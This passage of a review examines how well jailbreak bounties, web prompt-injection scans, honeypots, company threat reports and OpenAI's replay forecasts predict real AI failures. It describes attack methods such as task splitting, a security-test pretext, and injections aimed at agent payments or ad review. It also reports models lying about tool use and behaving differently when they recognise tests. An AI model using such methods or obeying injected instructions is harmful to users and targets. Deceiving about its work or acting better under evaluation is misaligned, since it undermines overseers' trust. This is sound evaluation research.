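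A success rate for single messages is little help in predicting universal jailbreaks, because a method that hides one question from a filter will often hide the next. If the chances of success on each question were independent, an attack with a 4.4% chance on each would work on all eight about once in 70 billion tries, and the 300,000 or so chats in the demo would almost certainly not include one that did. People also repair their methods as they go. On the sixth question, the winners each needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader.

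Two differences made the demo easier to attack than a deployed system. Real attackers would not have a grader to check whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged for the whole week, although it could normally update them or investigate users who kept triggering them.

### What people and traffic changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of further attack that worked against the first design. One splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, which the model puts back together. The other gets the model to disguise its answer. The first design had separate filters for messages and answers, and neither could reliably connect the two. The team therefore replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the message that prompted it.

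The designers had expected disguised answers, and in 2025 they had already trained the message filter to block users who tried to set up a code with the model. The synthetic data therefore covered this category of attack, but people found versions that the filters did not recognise, a gap that a benchmark counting only categories would have missed.

The team made other changes in response to ordinary traffic. It expanded the list of allowed content and reset the thresholds because of the prototype's refusals, and it adopted a two-stage design to reduce the compute needed to check every conversation. The first stage uses little compute, checks everything, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate filter. In the final version, the first stage uses Claude's internal activity, which the model has already computed.

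The next table compares four designs that people attacked in paid programmes. A jailbreak is "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
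| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the final version the most robust of the four, but one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence for that. If it were as vulnerable as the separate filters, that many attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Combining the three newer designs gives stronger evidence that the redesign helped. Together they had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters. However, the team also changed the Claude model behind the filters, half of the questions and the rewards between programmes, which could have affected the result.

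Human tests can miss weaknesses too. In the paid programme, nobody got the two-stage design to answer all eight questions in close to the detail an unprotected model would give. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has also reported what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Program-generated attacks are therefore not always weaker than human ones.

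The fall in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's publicity suggests. In the newer paper's comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a fall of 87% because it compares the final version's 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points estimated from those 19 conversations.

The team set the thresholds so that the separate filters and the exchange classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and both refused less than that in production. Recorded harmless messages therefore gave usable thresholds, unlike the curated prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues tested.

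### Synthetic data for training and for testing

Training examples don't have to match the mix of attacks that a filter will meet. A filter can learn from many strange examples as long as it learns to separate harmful from harmless content correctly, and a good test will show where it doesn't. A bad test is more dangerous than unrepresentative training examples, because developers may release a faulty filter that passed it.

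A synthetic test is most likely to have this flaw when the same people made the test and the training data, since both can leave out the same things. Sharma and colleagues tried to avoid this by setting aside 5,681 attacks whose techniques did not appear in the augmented training data. But the same team made both sets and chose the filters' thresholds partly by how many attacks in their jailbreak dataset the filters caught. After a year of further work, Cunningham and colleagues warned that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases, and recommended regular human red-teaming as well.

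These results show that a filter trained on synthetic data can hold off paid attackers for many hours, but not that synthetic data is better than logged attacks, because neither paper includes a comparable filter trained on logged attacks alone. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a model to refuse recorded attacks that had succeeded in red-teaming, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from text to code. They give no figures, and they trained the model itself, not a filter.

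Later filters were probably trained directly on some human attacks. For one test, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks had never been used in training, which implies that other red-teamers' attacks had been. If so, the later filters are a weaker test of purely synthetic training than the 2025 filters.

### How far the result extends

Anthropic tested its own product, wrote the questions and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. But it also published the failures, including the experts' success against the two-stage design, so there is less reason to suspect it of hiding bad results. The testers wanted prizes and, like other competition players, may not behave as criminals would. The deployed filters also did not have to match the ones the public attacked. Anthropic warned in its safeguards report that the filters it was releasing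 in May 2025 were smaller and tuned to refuse less, so they might be less robust.

The subject matter was also unusually narrow. Few ordinary users need anything close to instructions for making chemical weapons, so a filter can block many related requests without bothering many people. Even so, the 2025 filters flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Separating harmful from harmless requests is probably harder in computer security, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws.

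Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected to this goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks makes sense if an attacker needs dozens of answers, but counting only those jailbreaks leaves out most of the important failures if a single answer can do serious damage.

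This definition mattered in a dispute over another Anthropic model. Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards against misuse for hacking and found no universal jailbreak. Soon afterwards, the US government restricted access to the model over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws found using the jailbreak were minor and that other public models could find them too. The statement does not explain how Anthropic trained these safeguards, so the episode is not evidence about synthetic training data.

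Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak, and their report led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The new filter also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic already knew about the technique when it trained the filter, so the 99% figure is little evidence of how well the filter will block the next one.

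## Attacks recorded against deployed chatbots and agents

Anthropic invited the people who attacked its filters, and many hoped to win a prize. Uninvited attacks leave traces on public web pages, on decoy servers and in the logs of companies that run AI models.

### Prompt injections on public web pages

Researchers can find prompt injections on public web pages without access to private logs. The most detailed count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. Two reviewers then checked the matches, often in groups of similar ones.

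Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were instructions aimed at an AI. Others came from tutorials, documentation or articles about prompt injection, so counting keyword matches alone would have more than doubled the total. The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites).

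| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The rows overlap because an injection can have several aims. Most of the disruptive injections are requests for random numbers, repeated words or other nonsense. Only 157 contain commands, for instance to delete a database.

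Site operators planted about four fifths of the Common Crawl injections, often to keep AI scrapers from reusing their content. They are attackers only in a loose sense, and a test built from their instructions would mostly measure how easily a page's owner can deter a model from reading it. The counts are also a poor guide to how many people write injections, because one template accounts for half of the hosts and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections.

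Google ran a similar search on several Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages each and published the results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, notes meant to improve AI summaries, and traps for scrapers, such as a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at theft or destruction looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

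Google also reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no totals, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described more serious attacks in March 2026. Its report covers 12 cases and 22 techniques from its own monitoring of the web. One injection tries to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account. A scam page advertising "military glasses" contains 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but also says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker.

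Destroying data accounts for 14.2% of attackers' aims in Unit 42's data, while only about 1% of the injections counted by Khodayari and colleagues contain commands of any kind. The two teams used different definitions and probably looked at different kinds of pages, which could explain the gap. But outsiders can't check this because Unit 42 doesn't publish how many pages it scanned, how many injections it found, or whether it counted pages or single prompts. Its report also gives two different figures, 9.5% and 5.5%, for the share of attacks on content moderation.

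Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks, which is another reason to want independent support. The academic count supports most of the aims that Unit 42 lists, though the count has no category for payment fraud. It doesn't support Unit 42's view of how common the serious attacks are.

Other security companies have reported fraud. Forcepoint found ten injections whose aims included financial fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Zscaler documented two campaigns: a payment scam disguised as software documentation and a fake cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers manipulated search results so that agents would find their pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

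Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint nevertheless thinks templates shared across websites suggest organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy sharing, but say it doesn't show coordination. People may be copying a joke or an anti-scraping trick.

### Whether the web injections work

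None of these scans shows an injection succeeding against a deployed agent, because a web page does not record what its readers did. Khodayari and colleagues therefore tried 100 distinct injections on 13 models in the laboratory. They gave each model the page in four formats and asked it for a summary.

The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. Small models had their highest rate, 8%, when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden.

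These rates may be too low, because some models may never have received the injected instructions. About half of the injections in the full collection are in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page, and apparently only one of the four formats includes headers. In that format, about a quarter of the runs failed because the input was too long for some models. Summarising also gives a model nothing to buy or delete, so the experiment can't show how often an agent with a payment tool would follow an injected instruction.

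### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, has no legitimate users, so everyone who contacts it is scanning the internet or looking for something to exploit. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) used decoys to catch AI agents that break into servers. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) imitated a range of AI services, and *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) imitated Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own machines. The 2026 decoys had no model behind them and ran none of the code they received, so they could record attempts but not successes.

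| Decoys | Period | Total recorded | Notable activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworr and Volkov | About three months, reported in January 2025 | 8,130,731 attempts | 8 possible AI agents |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses | 601 requests carrying a program that steals credentials |
| Elzer and colleagues | 84 days, to 20 September 2026 | 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses | Attempts to read private files and mine cryptocurrency |

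On the Ollama decoys, 79% of requests were only for information about the server or its models. Most of the prompts were sums and other trivial tasks that check whether a model is answering. Of about 56,000 prompts, 19 were for harmful content, such as a drug recipe. But the decoys received 501 requests to download models altered so that they no longer refuse. A person with such a model doesn't need a jailbreak, so some people who want harmful answers won't appear in jailbreak logs.

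The number of requests depended heavily on how the decoys behaved. The two that always gave fixed answers recorded 203,303 requests, while the two that could do simple sums and remember earlier requests recorded 87,584 from about as many addresses. Elzer and colleagues associate the higher figure with automated retries. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, so a developer who drew test inputs from this log at random would take more than a fifth of them from that address.

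Most visitors to the decoys run by Hammouchi and Lenzini also attempted little, and 71% of the addresses sent a single request. Three addresses sent all 601 requests containing the credential stealer. The program was written to search a server for about 80 kinds of named secret and use what it found to enter cloud services. It was designed to return the results inside an ordinary-looking reply, so monitoring for suspicious outgoing connections would not have detected the theft. A second version appeared three days later and covered more cloud systems.

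This attack shows that some real attackers are sophisticated. The senders also used repetition, trying the program on 14 variants of the same web address. The attack exploited the software around the model rather than the model itself, so a benchmark of jailbreaks and prompt injections would leave it out.

The eight possible AI agents among eight million attempts are harder to interpret. Reworr and Volkov hid instructions in their servers' responses and looked for attackers that obeyed them. They then used response time to separate AI agents, which typically answered within 1.7 seconds, from people. At least one of the eight answered so slowly that it may have been a person. But the method would miss any agent that ignored the hidden instructions, and AI agents were much less capable when the count was made.

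The most capable attackers may also recognise decoys and leave. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an attacking agent that identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19% of the time without the list. In the log, an attacker who leaves at once looks like a harmless scanner.

### What AI companies find in their own logs

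Companies that run models can see attacks that no web scan or decoy would record. Google's threat-intelligence group searched its Gemini logs for known government-backed hackers and published the results in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025). It found a handful of low-effort jailbreak attempts, in which the hackers copied public jailbreaks and changed little except the final request, and Gemini refused. In its October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and found that they mostly used AI to speed up their existing methods.

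A later Google report, from November 2025, describes a hacker who did adapt after Gemini refused to help. The hacker got useful answers by claiming to be taking part in a security competition, a pretext that required no technical skill.

The companies choose which cases to publish in these reports, and they usually describe groups or accounts without giving the number of attempts or the number of conversations they searched, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate.

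In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a hacking group it calls GTG-1002, and said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group built a system that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

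The jailbreak was fairly simple. The hackers told Claude that it was helping a security company test its defences, and they split the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own. They relied mostly on standard, openly available hacking tools. The sophisticated part was how they organised the operation, which let them run many tasks quickly with little human effort.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days tracing its extent, banning accounts and warning the victims. It says GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually exposed the group, so detection depended on a pattern across many requests. Most of the group's messages might look harmless in a test that replayed them one at a time, and a model that answered them would appear to have done nothing wrong.

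The account comes only from Anthropic, which did not publish the technical traces that outside investigators would need to check it. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or invented passwords, so the attackers had to verify its work. Even if Anthropic overestimates how much Claude did alone, the case shows that a well-resourced group can get past a deployed model's safeguards and use the model in real intrusions.

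### What Microsoft's testers say

Microsoft's red team thinks simple methods are often enough to break an AI system. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues draw on more than 80 test operations. One of their eight lessons is that an attacker doesn't need to compute gradients. For example, they got past a model's refusals by writing harmful instructions on an image. They also recommend looking at the whole product, because an old flaw in ordinary software may be easier to exploit than the model.

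This judgement comes from experienced professionals who have seen many real products, including unreleased ones. It is good evidence that simple attacks can work on such products, but weaker evidence about what criminals do, because the testers had permission to attack and chose their own methods. The paper doesn't report how often simple and sophisticated methods succeeded, so it can't show which worked better. It also isn't fully independent of the phishing research, since it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the same point.

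### When recorded attacks are weaker than synthetic ones

Most recorded attacks on AI systems are crude, like the blurred logos that phishers use, but many also seem to fail. A test built from them could therefore give a developer a more reassuring result than a synthetic test would. In the laboratory, the closed models followed 0.6% of the web injections, while GPT-4o failed 20% of the time on the synthetic AgentDojo test. The tasks and models differ, so the size of the gap means little, but the web injections are clearly an easy test.

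A log can understate the danger even if it records every attempt. Suppose 99% of attempts are crude and succeed 0.1% of the time, while 1% are skilled and succeed 40% of the time. The overall success rate is about 0.5%, and skilled attackers account for four fifths of the successes. A test of 100 attempts drawn at random from a large log has a 37% chance of containing no skilled attacks, in which case it would probably record no failures. A synthetic test with equal numbers of crude and skilled attacks would give a failure rate of about 20%.

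The 0.5% figure is the correct forecast for an average attempt, but a poor one for an attack by a group like GTG-1002. The 20% figure is closer for such an attack, even though it greatly overstates the ordinary failure rate. The difference matters more if skilled attackers also do more harm per success. That seems likely, since a spy who steals a company's files does more harm than a prankster who gets a silly answer.

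Real logs are worse than this example because they capture some kinds of attack better than others. A keyword search easily finds pranks with obvious wording, but Khodayari and colleagues warn that their search could miss disguised or non-English injections and pages that show an injection only to AI agents. Attacks that succeed unnoticed may never be labelled as attacks. If operators find 90% of the crude attempts and 20% of the skilled ones, the skilled share in the example falls from 1% to about 0.2%, and the measured success rate from 0.5% to about 0.2%.

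The mix of attacks can also change after the developer has collected the log. Google expects prompt injections to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more useful targets and attackers automate their work. Few people will try to make an agent pay a bill while most agents have no way to pay, so a log from that period will contain few such attacks. A developer who later adds a payment tool can learn little from the old log about what attackers will try next.

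## OpenAI's forecasts from replayed production conversations

To find out whether a log predicts failures, researchers have to make a forecast from it, release the system and count what goes wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with ordinary ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method, deployment simulation, forecasts how often a new model will misbehave across all its traffic, most of which is harmless. It compares forecasts with later outcomes more directly than any of the work on attacks does, although it isn't a test built from attacks.

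### From old conversations to predicted rates

The method has five steps:

1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model reads what remains and writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The team adds any it finds to its list.
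4. A grader, which is also a language model, checks every answer for each behaviour on the list. The share of answers it flags is the forecast, and the team freezes both the forecasts and the grader's instructions.
5. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations, and the team compares the two rates.

For example, if the grader flags 25 of 100,000 replayed answers as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all hateful answers, both figures are half what they should be, and the forecast can still look accurate.

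The data cover about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the rest are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

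OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, conversations from business accounts and its own staff, and all traffic from its coding product Codex and from the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models. The rates therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

### A rival test that also came from logs

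Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already used when deciding on releases. It consists of real production prompts that OpenAI chose because earlier models had answered them badly. The study therefore compares a representative sample of logs with a selected one, and provides no evidence on how well synthetic prompts would have predicted the same rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* could suggest that the rival test was synthetic, because it describes deployment simulation as using real conversations in place of synthetic test questions.

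A test built only from past failures can mislead even when every prompt is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model fails in 50 of 100,000 conversations, and its developer makes a test from those 50. A new model fails in only 20 of them, so failures seem to have fallen by 60%. But the new model also fails in 60 other conversations that the old one handled well, so its real rate is 80 per 100,000, 60% higher than before. The test could only detect failures that the two models share, while a random sample of all the conversations would also have included the new model's new failures.

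OpenAI's set draws on the failures of several older models, which should reduce the problem. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. Benchmarks that keep only the successful attacks from a competition have the same weakness.

### Whether a behaviour would become more common

The easiest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of disallowed content over three changes of model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2, then to GPT-5.4. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

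The gap comes from five cases. Two concern help with violent crime, and three concern extremist content, where no model failed any Challenging Prompt. The score was 0% before and after each release, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a wrong forecast. That is reasonable, since a test that no model fails can't be used to predict a change. But the simulation's forecasts for extremism were based on very low rates. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, a difference of about one answer in a sample of 200,000. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7.

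In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, which is little better than guessing.

The 92% also depends on knowing which rates actually changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer can't know that before release and has to go by the predicted changes. According to the rounded rates in the paper, the simulation predicted a change of at least that size in 12 of the 27 cases. It had the direction right in 10 of those, and in 7 the real change was also that large. In one of the two wrong forecasts, the simulation predicted that help with violent crime would fall by more than half from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but it rose by about a quarter. Forecasts with this record are still useful, at least as a reason to investigate.

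### How close the rates were

For all 20 behaviours in the three newer models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

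The correlation is limited evidence that the simulation forecasts well, because common behaviours usually stay common and rare ones rare. The published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. All figures are per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Real rate after release | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.2's rate |
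|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Invented facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

The simulation's estimates were closer to the real rates than those from Challenging Prompts for 6 of the 9 behaviours that both tests cover. Challenging Prompts scores aren't rates, so Williams and colleagues had to convert them. For each behaviour, they fitted a line through the three older models' scores and real rates, then used it to estimate a rate for GPT-5.4. A line fitted to only three points is unreliable. GPT-5.4 gave no bad answers to the prompts about non-violent crime, so the estimate was 0.7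 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. This error and those for sexual content and extremism account for nearly all of the simulation's advantage.

The simulation's estimates were too low for 12 of the 20 behaviours. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, an underestimate is usually worse than an overestimate.

### The claim that failed

Before seeing any outcomes, Williams and colleagues publicly registered the claim that their forecasts would beat a simple rule that each behaviour will be as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. The claim failed. The forecasts were closer than the rule for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse.

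The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. If a forecast gives a rate of *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* answers, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and lower is better. It penalises errors on common behaviours most. The simulation did very well on lying about tools, which more than tripled, but its misses on invented facts and calculator hacking cost it more than it gained there.

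Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the rule for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the rule predicts no change, so its forecasts for those behaviours must be wrong by at least that factor, and selecting them favours the simulation. The rule is the right baseline for any replay because an operator who already measures the old model's failures can use those rates as forecasts without further work.

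Despite the word "before" in the paper's title, its main results use forecasts made after GPT-5.4's release. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation, registered the forecasts used in the main results on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. The March forecasts didn't clearly beat either rival (*p* = 0.64 against the old rates and 0.13 against Challenging Prompts).

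The improvements did not help everywhere. In its 5 March system card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's answers would comply with its harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. The April forecast was 36.5, which was further from the real rate of 63.4.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in its analysis. Correcting the estimates from Challenging Prompts improved them, which raised the *p*-value for beating them from 0.006 to 0.047. The team had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simple rule look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues report both errors and warn against treating the 0.047 as confirmation. Few AI developers publish enough about their forecasts for anyone to find such mistakes.

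### Where the errors came from

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The simulation had predicted that the behaviour would be less common than in GPT-5.2, but it became more than three times as common.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can discover new problems. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found it when they later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 answers. The method could therefore detect calculator hacking in one model and still badly misjudge how common it would be in another.

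A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, for instance if a search tool returns something different. It can also go wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 both on conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2 and on conversations they had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations should reproduce its real rate, so any difference comes from the replay environment. The difference between the two replays comes from the change in conversations. The two errors multiply:

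forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations ÷ real rate)

Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, the replay on the model's own conversations gives 20, and the forecast from the older conversations is 25. The environment halves the rate and the older conversations then raise it by a quarter, so the two errors partly cancel, and the forecast is 62.5% of the real rate instead of 50%.

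Most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4 came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software running the model differed from the production version, and they say they have since fixed this.

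That is encouraging for the method, since engineers can improve an environment but can't control what users type. But the four models are closely related and run in the same chat product, and the study provides no evidence about larger changes in what a model can do. Even within one release, rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from adjustments OpenAI made to the product during the release. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations to reduce the resulting error. Forecasts from older public conversations in WildChat were less accurate but still useful.

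A larger change came in 2026, when OpenAI staff tried out a model that works on tasks for long periods. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they edit files, run programs and call other services. A new model may take an action that the old one never took, so the log doesn't contain its result. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

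Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. The simulated session passed as the real one 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% means the judge could not tell the sessions apart.

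Simulated sessions can look realistic without reproducing the real failure rate, so the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks. It misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. This test checks the simulator but doesn't compare a forecast for a new model with that model's later behaviour.

OpenAI kept using both kinds of replay. It calls the forecasts for chat traffic "still experimental" in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and says that some have significant biases. The GPT-5.6 system card also has a section on these forecasts. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which drew about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

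### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and 0.2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it misbehaves in about 0.22% of tests and 1.9% of real conversations, so its real rate is nearly nine times its test rate. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

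Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by giving complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated conversations. Its reasoning suggests it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the production conversations it mistook for tests involved school assignments or users trying out what the model could do.

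A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. In tests of scheming and cheating, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of production conversations. Broader reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want, appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from those tests and 0.12% of production conversations. The rates in simulated deployment were all within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. According to a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and unexpected file changes can also make a model suspect a test, in both real and simulated use.

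Recognition doesn't explain why the simulation beat Challenging Prompts. Those prompts also come from production, and OpenAI says tests drawn from production traffic don't have this problem. The comparison included no jailbreak benchmark. The tests the copy recognised were mathematics problems, coding tasks and staged opportunities to cheat or deceive. A jailbreak benchmark may be just as easy to recognise, since it sends disguised harmful requests one after another in a fixed format. But a real jailbreak can look artificial too, so the gap between test and deployment might be smaller for attacks than for ordinary requests.

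### Misbehaviour too rare to find

A replay can only find behaviour that occurs in the sample. The chance of seeing a behaviour at least once is given by the formula for repeated attacks, with the number of answers in place of the number of attempts and the behaviour's rate in place of the success rate.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give the example of a sample of 100,000 answers. If a behaviour's true rate is 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. In general, a sample of *n* answers will probably contain a behaviour if its rate is above 3/*n*. A replay that finds nothing in 100,000 answers therefore doesn't rule out a rate of 0.002%, which would mean 2,000 failures a day on a service that gives 100 million answers a day.

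Finding one case also isn't enough to estimate a rate. If one case turns up in 100,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.00003% to 0.006%. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

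Williams and colleagues used a stricter version of this calculation to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. They assumed that their audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only about one in 200 samples. The audit found nothing new, so they concluded that GPT-5.4 had no new misbehaviour above roughly that rate. The statistics are fine, but the conclusion depends on the audit being as sensitive as they assumed. The main evidence for its sensitivity is that it could detect calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

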